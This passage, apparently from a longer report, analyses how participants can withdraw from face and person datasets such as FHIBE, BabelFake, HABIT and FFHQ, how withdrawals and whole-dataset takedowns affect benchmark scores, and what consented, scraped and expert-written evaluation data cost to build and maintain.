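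Participants agreed that withdrawing would not undo what other people had already done with their pictures. Published FHIBE scores stand, and companies can keep any improvements they made to their software after testing it on the dataset. This concession would matter more to participants if FHIBE were a training set. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) opens with an email from UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records on half a million people, telling researchers that some participants had withdrawn. The paper counts a person's data as deleted from a trained model only if the model ends up as if it had never been trained on that data. For many kinds of model, the only sure way to achieve this is to train again from scratch. Testing a model on a picture doesn't change the model, so most FHIBE users have nothing to retrain. The exception is developers who train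 bias-reduction methods on the pictures, as Sony allows.

Even if nobody withdraws, every picture will eventually leave the dataset, because Sony won't keep anyone's data for more than 20 years.

### Withdrawal from BabelFake and HABIT

A withdrawal can affect far more than the person's own recordings. *BabelFake* (Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, 2026) is a benchmark for deepfake detectors, built from recordings of 496 people speaking five languages. It has about 20,000 real clips and 380,000 AI-generated fakes. Many fakes combine two participants, for example by putting one person's face on another's video or using a cloned voice. When someone withdraws, the team removes every clip that uses their face or voice. If a typical fake draws on two people, one withdrawal would remove about 1,500 fakes, or 0.4% of them, twice that person's share of the participants.

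Segna and colleagues keep a list of recipients, who must delete the files carrying the withdrawn participant's ID. This is less work than replacing the whole dataset, but every recipient learns which participant has left. FHIBE's users could learn this too by comparing two versions. The BabelFake consent form sets no deadline, and participants had to accept that the team might be unable to recall copies it had already sent.

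An open licence leaves the builder with even less control. *HABIT* (Song, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset for training robots to work near people, which has the same problem with withdrawal although it isn't a benchmark. The team published it under an open Creative Commons licence. If a participant withdraws, the team removes their recordings from the copies it controls within 14 business days and stops using them in its own training and tests. It can't recall copies that other people have downloaded, and the licence allows those people to keep sharing them. Although participants had agreed to appear unblurred, the team therefore blurred all the faces before release, which protects people even if copies are never deleted.

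Only about ten people appear in HABIT's 10,563 recordings, so if they contributed equally, one withdrawal would remove about a tenth of the dataset. The participants are also employees. The team guaranteed in writing that withdrawing would not affect their jobs, but a participant may still hesitate to withdraw knowing how much data would be lost.

### Getting out of a scraped dataset

People in a scraped dataset first have to discover that they are in it. Brett Gaylor, a Canadian filmmaker, found his honeymoon photographs in MegaFace and IBM's Diversity in Faces, according to Harvey's *Creative Commons Biometrics*. IBM offered to remove pictures on request, but Lifehacker reported that the company had not made the dataset public, so people couldn't check whether they were included. NBC, which had reported on the dataset, built a search tool for them.

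NVIDIA made more effort with FFHQ, a set of 70,000 faces that it copied from Flickr as a benchmark for image generators. NVIDIA's *Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ)* page has a search tool and instructions for removal. Someone who finds their photograph must first go to Flickr and tag it "no_cv" (no computer vision), switch it to a licence that forbids redistribution or altered versions, make it private, or delete it. They must then email NVIDIA, which checks all of that user's photographs and updates the dataset.

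Only photographers can use this procedure directly, because the search tool needs a Flickr username and only the account's owner can tag, hide or delete a photograph. Someone whose friend took the picture has to guess which friend and then persuade them to act. Children are in the weakest position, and many will have grown up without knowing that the dataset exists. Age labels from a later dataset built on FFHQ put 12,581 of the faces under 18 (quoted in Harvey, 2023, *FFHQ Dataset*).

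Harvey's main objection is that NVIDIA offers an opt-out to people who never opted in. He checked whether all 67,646 original photographs were still public on Flickr. In 2019, 3,262 of them were not, and by August 2023 this had risen to 7,734, or 11%. They were all still in FFHQ, because NVIDIA distributes its own copies. People close accounts for many reasons, so this isn't a count of objections to the dataset. But each of those photographs already met NVIDIA's first condition for removal, and the only remaining step was to email the company. Harvey checked every photograph from outside NVIDIA, so the company could run the same check regularly and remove photographs without requiring an email.

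| Dataset | How someone asks to leave | What the builder removes | Deadline | Copies that other people hold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FHIBE | Email or website, then an identity check | Pictures and labels, which Sony replaces | 30 days | Users must delete the whole old version |
| BabelFake | Request to the team | Recordings and all fakes made from them | None given | Recipients must delete that person's files |
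| HABIT | Dedicated email address | All recordings of the person | 14 business days | Beyond the team's control |
| FFHQ | Change on Flickr, then an email | Photographs from that Flickr account | None given | Beyond NVIDIA's control |

### When a whole dataset is withdrawn

Builders sometimes withdraw an entire dataset, which should be easier to enforce than one person's request. The creators of DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M took both datasets down in April 2019. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) investigated whether researchers stopped using them. They listed the datasets and models derived from each one, collected the papers that cited any of these, and read a sample of about 20% to see which had used the data. Across these two datasets and a third, Labeled Faces in the Wild, they read 946 papers.

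In the sample, papers published in 2020 used DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times and MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times. Scaled up to all the citing papers, those counts come to about 370 and 275 uses in the first full year after the takedowns. Some of the researchers may have finished their experiments before April 2019. But Peng and colleagues missed some derivatives and did not look at use outside published research, so they treat their counts as minimums.

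Princeton CITP, the university's centre for technology policy, counted 135 papers that used Duke's data, at least 116 of them through derived datasets. One of these, DukeMTMC-ReID, consists of cropped images for recognising the same person on different cameras, and researchers used it far more than the original. Peng and colleagues could no longer find the original DukeMTMC anywhere, but two derived datasets with its images were still available. They found the original MS-Celeb-1M on two sites, and also found five derived datasets and 20 code repositories with models trained on it.

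Poor communication made withdrawals less effective. The licence for MS-Celeb-1M prohibited distributing the data or anything derived from it, but Microsoft removed the licence along with the website, so people with copies could no longer look up the rules. *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (Luccioni, Corry and colleagues, 2022) compares six cases in which creators withdrew all or part of a dataset. Only the creators of Tiny Images publicly asked people to stop using the data and delete their copies. Even then, CIFAR-10, which draws on Tiny Images, remained in use.

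Luccioni and colleagues recommend a public report on each withdrawal, a permanent identifier for each dataset and a central list of withdrawn datasets. Peng and colleagues want conferences to make authors check whether a dataset has been retracted. These measures would help researchers who don't know that a dataset has been withdrawn, but they wouldn't stop researchers who don't care.

More recently, some publishers have moved to retract papers that used problematic datasets. The Transmitter's *Springer Nature retracts, removes nearly 40 publications that trained neural networks* reports that Springer Nature planned to retract 38 publications that had used versions of one discredited dataset. But Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement* reports that after journals retracted several papers that relied on problematic datasets from Kaggle, other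 journals or authors published more.

FHIBE avoids two of these failures because Sony knows who registered and tells them plainly to delete the data. Its ban on sharing or altering the images should also limit derivatives if users obey it.

### How far can a withdrawal move a score?

Suppose a model gets a share a of n test items right, and the builder removes m of them. The score rises most if the model got all m wrong. It then has the same number of right answers, a × n, out of only n − m items, and the rise is

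a × m/(n − m).

The score falls most if the model got all m right, and the fall is

(1 − a) × m/(n − m).

If a model is right on 90% of FHIBE's 10,318 images and ten people with six images each withdraw, its score can rise by at most 0.53 percentage points or fall by at most 0.06. The limits differ because the model makes few errors, so removing an image it got wrong changes the score more than removing one it got right.

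Subgroup scores are much more sensitive to a withdrawal. FHIBE's 50 groups average about 200 images, so one person with six images can make up 3% of a group. Their withdrawal can raise a 90% score by up to 2.8 points, if the model failed on all six images, or lower it by up to 0.3, if it succeeded on all six. If the person who leaves is no different from the others, a typical change is about 0.4 points when the model's results on each image are independent, and about 0.9 when it succeeds or fails on all of a person's images together.

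Replacing the withdrawn images keeps the groups the same size, but it allows a larger change in accuracy. The model might have got all m old images right and get all m new ones wrong, or the reverse, so accuracy can rise or fall by up to m/n.

| Images withdrawn | Largest rise without replacement | Largest fall without replacement | Largest change either way with replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 10,318 | 0.53 points | 0.06 points | 0.58 points |
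| 6 of a group of 200 | 2.8 points | 0.3 points | 3.0 points |

Small changes like these can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A gets 180 of 200 images right and model B gets 178. If the six withdrawn images are ones that A got right and B got wrong, A drops to 174 of 194, or 89.7%, while B has 178 of 194, or 91.8%. This is an extreme case, but when a developer is choosing between two models with close scores, their order can depend on who has withdrawn.

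### Keeping scores comparable

Testers should at least report which version of a dataset they used. Peng and colleagues could not identify the dataset in 42 of the 446 citations they examined, and none of the 38 datasets they checked had a stable identifier. A version number lets readers see that two scores may not be comparable, but it doesn't make them comparable.

Testers can compare models scored on different versions of the dataset if they store each model's result on every image. Suppose a tester scores an old model on version 1 and, two years later, a new model on version 2, after Sony has replaced 60 images. The two versions share 10,258 images. The tester excludes the 60 removed images from the old model's results and the 60 replacements from the new model's, then compares the models on the shared images. Nobody has to run the old model again, which matters because its maker may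 have retired it.

Recalculating accuracy after someone withdraws is simple because accuracy is an average, so the tester can drop that person's items and average the rest. Average precision, a common score for object detectors, is harder to recalculate. It ranks all of a model's detections by confidence, so the tester has to store every predicted box and its confidence. Face verification scores pairs of images. If a test uses every possible pair and includes more than 10,000 images of other people, withdrawing a person with six images removes 15 same-person pairs and more than 60,000 pairs with other people.

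The shared set also shrinks with each version. Ten versions that each replace 60 of the original images would leave about 94% of them, but a small group could lose a much larger share. Combining several withdrawals into one release would mean fewer versions, but Sony's 30-day limit leaves little time to wait for them.

Replacing a participant well also requires a supply of suitable people. Sony AI says that it built FHIBE to evolve after publication, and it collected more pictures than it released. The surplus came from overrepresented groups, so Sony AI can probably replace a young participant from stored pictures but may have to recruit someone new to replace an older one.

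### Are stored results still personal data?

Under the GDPR, stored results remain personal data if someone could trace them to a participant by means they are reasonably likely to use. A FHIBE score for thousands of people is not personal data by that test. A line in a results file that reads "image 4817, face missed" probably is while the tester still has image 4817. Once the tester deletes the image, the line may be anonymous to them, but someone who kept a copy of the image could still match the line to a face.

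Some outputs reveal more than a right or wrong mark does. Sony validated FHIBE for testing face reconstruction and face super-resolution (software that sharpens a low-resolution face), and both produce another picture of the participant. A numerical face template can also identify someone. Keeping such outputs would defeat the purpose of withdrawing, so a tester should delete them with the original, as Segna and colleagues do with their fakes.

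Comparing models on the shared images requires no results from the person who left, so the tester can delete those results and keep the rest. After that, the tester can't check the old published score exactly, because the full set of results behind it is gone.

### Participants' claims against reproducible results

Participants have a strong case for being able to leave because they can't foresee how their lives will change. FHIBE includes people's pronouns, for example, and Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that this information could expose someone to discrimination in some jurisdictions. A participant who moves to such a place has an urgent reason to withdraw, while removing six of 10,318 images can raise a 90% score by only 0.05 points. Tools for making deepfakes from ordinary pictures may also improve, so someone who accepted the risk in 2023 may reasonably reject it later.

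Keeping old versions lets people check disputed results. If a company disputes an auditor's finding that its face detector fails on older women, and Sony has since withdrawn the version the auditor used, it becomes harder to expose a mistaken or dishonest result. Peng and colleagues cite Kate Crawford and Trevor Paglen, who similarly worry that when datasets disappear, people can't study the data behind systems that affect everyday life. Withdrawals could also make a test worse for the people it is meant to protect, if members of a small group leave more often than others.

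The EU's GDPR lets people withdraw consent, but its right to erasure has an exception for research that deletion would make impossible or seriously impair. A single withdrawal from a dataset of FHIBE's size would rarely do that much damage.

As a compromise, an independent archive could keep old versions under seal and open them only to settle disputes. That would help the auditor, but the archive would still hold the faces of participants who had asked for deletion, so builders would have to explain it before anyone signed. Sony told its participants it would delete their data, so it couldn't fairly add an archive afterwards.

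For pictures of faces, the participant's claim should usually take priority, since testers who prepare in advance can preserve most comparisons without the withdrawn images. Once Sony emails them about a withdrawal, they must delete the version they tested on. If they stored only the final score, they can't work out how their model did on the remaining images without running it again.

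## What does each kind of data cost?

Sony will have to pay for handling withdrawals as long as it offers FHIBE, but its published costs cover only building the dataset. Hutiri and Hoag report about $308,500 for collecting the images and about $450,000 in fixed costs for quality assurance, legal services and a data platform. The total of $758,500 is about $74 for each of the 10,318 photographs.

That total excludes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and programme managers. If each had spent six months on FHIBE, at a cost to Sony of $100,000 a year, their time would have added $1.25 million.

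Ramaswamy and colleagues paid $1.08 per photograph for GeoDE, or about $67,000 in total, and that figure also excludes the researchers' time. They call cost the main drawback of their method and say it limited the size of the dataset. Yet a FHIBE photograph cost about 68 times as much as a GeoDE one, or 28 times as much excluding Sony's fixed costs.

### Why photographs of people cost more

GeoDE contains pictures of objects, and its workers had instructions to avoid photographing people. Only 0.78% of the pictures contained identifiable information. FHIBE shows identifiable people and records sensitive facts about them, so Sony's lawyers, its AI Ethics Office and outside lawyers reviewed the project. Sony assessed ten data vendors, ran trials with six and hired four, after checking that each could collect valid consent and would pay at least the local minimum wage. It also removed personal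 details from the pictures, such as licence plates and text on documents.

Labels explain much of the rest. A GeoDE photograph needs little more than the object's name, which the worker already knows because Appen asked for that object. FHIBE needed 296 annotators to mark joints, faces and body regions, and 184 quality assurance workers, one for every 56 published photographs. Sony also paid for pictures it didn't publish, including those with logos, those whose consent it couldn't verify, and extra pictures from overrepresented groups.

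Hutiri and Hoag don't break down the $450,000, so outsiders can't tell how much of it went to lawyers. A team that already has a data platform also can't tell whether it would save a large part of that sum or very little on a similar dataset.

### The price of scraping

Scraping can be almost free at the start. *OKBench* (2025) describes software that turns the previous day's news articles into multiple-choice questions. On 22 March 2025, the software produced 2,350 questions for about $4.21 in model fees, of which $2.48 was for writing them with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and $1.73 was for checking them. This works out to less than a fifth of a cent per question and includes no payment to the newspapers.

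Each usable question costs more when most of the collected material is unsuitable. *FinInteract* (2026), which tests whether models ask for clarification when a financial question is ambiguous, cost $0.31 in model fees per accepted question. Only about 11% of the candidate passages led to a usable question. The $0.31 excludes the cost of having people check 10–20% of the accepted questions.

Cleaning data by hand is expensive. *MMBench-Live* (2026), a test for models that handle images and text, costs about $30 to refresh with 6,000 new questions, but spot checks found that about 4% of the answers were wrong. At that rate, each edition would have roughly 240 errors, and finding them all would mean checking every question.

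*MRMR* (2025), a test of how well systems find relevant documents and images, paid $7 an hour. Each question took about 10 minutes to annotate and 4 to validate. At that rate, checking a whole edition of MMBench-Live would cost about $2,800. MRMR's annotators started from ready-made questions, but the work still cost about $1.63 per question, more than GeoDE paid for a new photograph with its label. For simple items, commissioning new data can therefore be cheaper than labelling existing data.

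Some material also takes a long time to gather. For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people who had built datasets with fairness in mind. One had spent two years downloading data by hand because the sites didn't allow scraping. Another had worked on a clinical dataset, then learned that French privacy law prevented its release.

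Legal exposure is the hardest cost to estimate, because most builders never face a claim. Illinois's biometric law allows $1,000 for each negligent violation. If a company took face measurements from scraped photographs without consent and lost in court, damages at that rate to 759 Illinois residents with one claim each would exceed FHIBE's published cost. But such claims are uncertain, and Microsoft and Amazon defeated lawsuits over IBM's Diversity in Faces without a trial.

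When a dataset has to come down, much of the loss falls on people other than its builder. Researchers lose the work they based on it and may have their papers retracted. The builder's budget doesn't include these losses, so scraping looks cheaper to the builder than it is for the field as a whole.

Consented data can be cheap too, if someone else has already obtained the consent. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) searched 4.5 million chatbot conversations that users had agreed to share, many of them from free chatbot services. They spent about $768 turning some of these into test questions, although the parts they list add up to $786. This gave them at least 50 questions for each of 143 work activities, at no more than about 11 cents a question. Those activities are only 6.9% of the 2,087 in the US government's classification of work,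 and the team had to use AI to invent questions for the rest.

### What specialists charge

The price of a question from a specialist depends mainly on whether the specialist has to invent it. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) collected exam questions in 91 languages and paid native speakers $0.50 to $0.70 per question, plus small bonuses for questions that were hard to extract and for covering several subjects. Someone who supplied 2,000 questions could earn at most $1,650. Contributors could choose co-authorship instead of payment, which saves money, but co-authorship is worth little to someone outside research. The payments were for finding and preparing existing questions, so they don't show that the people who wrote the exams agreed to this use.

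Checking or answering prepared material also costs little per item. *KoBLEX* (2025), a test on Korean law, paid legal experts about $75 to revise 20 AI-drafted items and rate another 60, work expected to take two and a half hours. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a set of medical questions in Bangla, paid Bangladeshi doctors 20 taka, less than 20 US cents, for each reference answer. That came to 400–600 taka an hour, compared with about 346 for a newly recruited government doctor. This hourly rate implies only two or three minutes per answer, which seems short for a medical question. Doctors who rated answers earned slightly less than the government rate.

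Original problems are far more expensive. For *Soohak*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) set aside $260,000 for new mathematics problems and paid between $36 and $3,623 for each one they accepted, depending on which AI models failed to solve it. Contributors had to sign over their rights and declare that they hadn't used AI. Easier questions were quick to write, but a problem for the hardest set often took a day or more. At first, contributors could base a hard problem on a single specialised paper, but as AI search improved they increasingly had to combine several. Hard questions therefore tend to get more expensive as models improve.

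For FrontierMath's hardest tier, Epoch AI offered $7,500 for each problem that OpenAI's o4-mini could not solve, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*. Thirty mathematicians spent a weekend in May 2025 looking for such problems and found ten.

The total cost of FrontierMath isn't public. A pseudonymous commenter on the forum LessWrong, flying buttress, estimated it at $400,000 to $2 million, based on job advertisements that offered $300 to $1,000 per problem. The estimate assumes about 1,000 problems, but the benchmark had 350, including the hardest tier. For 350 problems, the commenter's lowest-cost assumptions would give a total of about $200,000, excluding the higher rewards.

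Wan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's GDPval, which tests AI on professional tasks from 44 occupations, cost at least $566,000, or about $429 for each of its 1,320 tasks. They assumed that five people reviewed each task for 109 minutes at the average wage for the occupation. But 109 minutes is how long reviewers spent on an AI's answers, not on the tasks, and the estimate excludes the cost of writing the tasks. Wan and colleagues rate their confidence in the estimate as low to medium.

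A rival set of more than 2,000 AI-written questions cost less than $1,000 to build, but its creators admit that GDPval's tasks are better and closer to what workers actually produce. For programming, *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes how AI models turned records of AI-assisted programming sessions into 242 test tasks, with under two hours of processing per task. Each human-written task in FrontierCode took the software's maintainers over 40 hours, which would cost more than $2,000 at $50 an hour.

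### How many items does a test need?

If F is the fixed cost, u is the cost of each additional item and n is the number of items, then

cost per item = F/n + u.

For FHIBE, F is $450,000 and u is about $29.90, so the cost per photograph is $43.61 + $29.90 = $73.51. With twice as many photographs it would have been about $52, and with 1,000 about $480. Small consented datasets therefore cost much more per item, although they cost less in total. The formula is a simplification, since some of the quality assurance costs in F would grow with the number of photographs.

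Tests can be fairly small because the margin of error depends on the number of items, not on how many people will use the system. For a 95% margin of E on a model's accuracy p, a tester needs

n = p(1 − p) × (1.96/E)².

The number of items needed is largest when p is 50%. A margin of 3 points then takes about 1,070 independent items, and a margin of 1 point takes about 9,600. Reducing the margin to a third takes nine times as many items.

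Training a model usually takes far more images than testing one, because the model has to learn what things look like in many settings, while a test only has to estimate how often it is wrong. The full ImageNet collection has 14.2 million images. Collecting that many would cost about $15 million at GeoDE's price per image, and about $425 million at FHIBE's $30 per image, which excludes fixed costs. Some of the curators Zhao and colleagues interviewed had turned to smaller evaluation datasets because they couldn't reconcile fairness with the scale that training requires.

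The table applies published prices to tests of these two sizes. Only FHIBE's row includes fixed costs, because the others' are unknown.

| Kind of item | Price of each item | 1,070 items (margin of 3 points) | 9,600 items (margin of 1 point) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written news question (OKBench) | $0.0018 | $2 | $17 |
| Existing exam question, highest rate (INCLUDE-2.0) | $0.83 | $880 | $7,900 |
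| Photograph of an object (GeoDE) | $1.08 | $1,200 | $10,400 |
| Photograph of a person (FHIBE) | $30, plus $450,000 in fixed costs | $482,000 | $737,000 |
| Professional task, review only (GDPval, estimate) | $429 | $459,000 | $4.1 million |
| Research-level maths problem (FrontierMath's hardest tier) | $7,500 | $8 million | $72 million |

The cost in the last row is why the hardest tests are small and their scores imprecise. Soohak's hardest set has 340 problems, and the best model that Son and colleagues tested solved about 30% of them, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Adding 730 more problems at the top rate, for a total of 1,070, would cost about $2.6 million.

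Fairness tests are also costly because each group needs its own sample. FHIBE would need about 19,200 people to measure a 90% score in every group with a margin of error of 3 points. Sony spent about $156 per participant on image collection, so the larger dataset would cost about $3.4 million at that rate, including fixed costs. With one photograph per person at $30, it might cost only about $1 million. But one photograph each would rule out face verification, and recruiting and vetting a person probably costs about the same however many pictures they send.

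### Keeping a test usable

Hutiri and Hoag give no figure for upkeep, but Sony's promise not to keep anyone's data for more than 20 years implies a minimum. To maintain FHIBE at its present size, Sony must replace all 1,981 people within that time. At $156 each, that averages about $15,000 a year, not counting staff to verify withdrawal requests, check new pictures and notify users.

A builder can spread the cost of creating a test over the years it stays useful. If FHIBE lasts ten years, the yearly cost is about $76,000, plus upkeep. If it became useless after 18 months, roughly the time between SWE-bench Verified's release and OpenAI's decision to stop reporting scores on it, the yearly cost would be over $500,000. Sony's ban on training may therefore protect its own investment as well as the participants.

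A test that is cheap to make can be replaced often, so it doesn't need to last. Running OKBench every day for a year would cost about $1,500, and refreshing MMBench-Live monthly would cost about $360. But these prices don't include human checking of each edition, and new questions make it harder to compare models tested at different times.

Errors can also waste money. When Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026, it dropped seven problems from the hardest tier of about 50. If each had earned the advertised reward of $7,500, the seven would have cost $52,500. The review must also have taken expert time, but Epoch AI lists only how many problems it changed.

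### What dataset curators said about the work

Zhao and colleagues interviewed curators from universities and companies between November 2023 and March 2024. Most of the curators were from North America and Europe. Sony Research funded the study, and several of the researchers worked at Sony AI. The study can't show how common each problem is, but it describes difficulties that rarely appear in a budget.

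Vendors made it hard to find out what workers earned. One curator believed the pay was fair across countries but couldn't get the figures because they were confidential. A builder who promises fair pay may therefore have to rely on a contractor's word. Sony required its vendors to pay at least the local minimum wage, but that is a low standard, and some of the curators wanted to pay more. Other curators had little contact with the workers, so they couldn't easily learn what was going wrong.

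One curator offered medical experts $75 or $100 an hour to label X-rays and other scans and still struggled to recruit them. Another found that reaching people in very small regions cost more, since a dataset builder might have to supply smartphones and hire local staff there.

Some curators tried to save legal costs by storing links instead of images, but the links broke. Each missing image has to be replaced with a similar one, or the dataset may become unbalanced. One curator expected replacing images to be the main maintenance task. This work often comes after the project's funding has ended.

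Data work also brings researchers little recognition. One curator called data "a second-class citizen in ML research", and others said that few publication venues prioritise it. This helps explain why datasets go unmaintained, since a researcher gains more from a new paper than from fixing links in an old dataset. One curator said that no university or company wanted to spend millions more each year on maintenance.

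### Who can afford consented data?

Large companies funded the most expensive tests in this section. Sony paid for FHIBE, and OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and built GDPval. A university team could more easily afford a set like GeoDE or KoBLEX, where each item needs little legal work or expert time. Tests of how AI treats people in small or vulnerable groups are hard to fund from either source, because they cost a lot and few customers demand them. One curator described clients who asked why they should care about the last 1% of customers if the other 99% would be fine.

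Companies that care only about cost also have a reason to wait for someone else to pay for a consented dataset. FHIBE is free to use, so Sony's competitors can test their systems on it without contributing anything, though Sony does gain a useful test and some good publicity.

Shared funding could reduce this problem. If ten companies split FHIBE's published bill, each would pay about $76,000, a modest sum for a large developer. Several datasets could also share a platform. If three datasets of FHIBE's size split the $450,000 platform cost equally, the cost per photograph would fall from $74 to about $44. The saving would probably be smaller, because recordings of children's voices, for example, would need different consent forms and legal advice.

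Zhao and colleagues recommend that funders pay for maintenance as well as for new research. This seems especially important for consented data, because a builder that promises to handle withdrawals must keep doing so after a typical research grant ends. A funder could set money aside for this work at the start, or agree to take it over if the builder closes.

Funders may also want control, as OpenAI's contract with Epoch AI for FrontierMath shows. A joint fund would need to give all its members the same access, and outsiders too if the results are to persuade the public. It would also have to decide which groups and tasks to include. One curator worried that a few companies already define what counts as fair, and a fund that only those companies could afford to join would let them keep that power.
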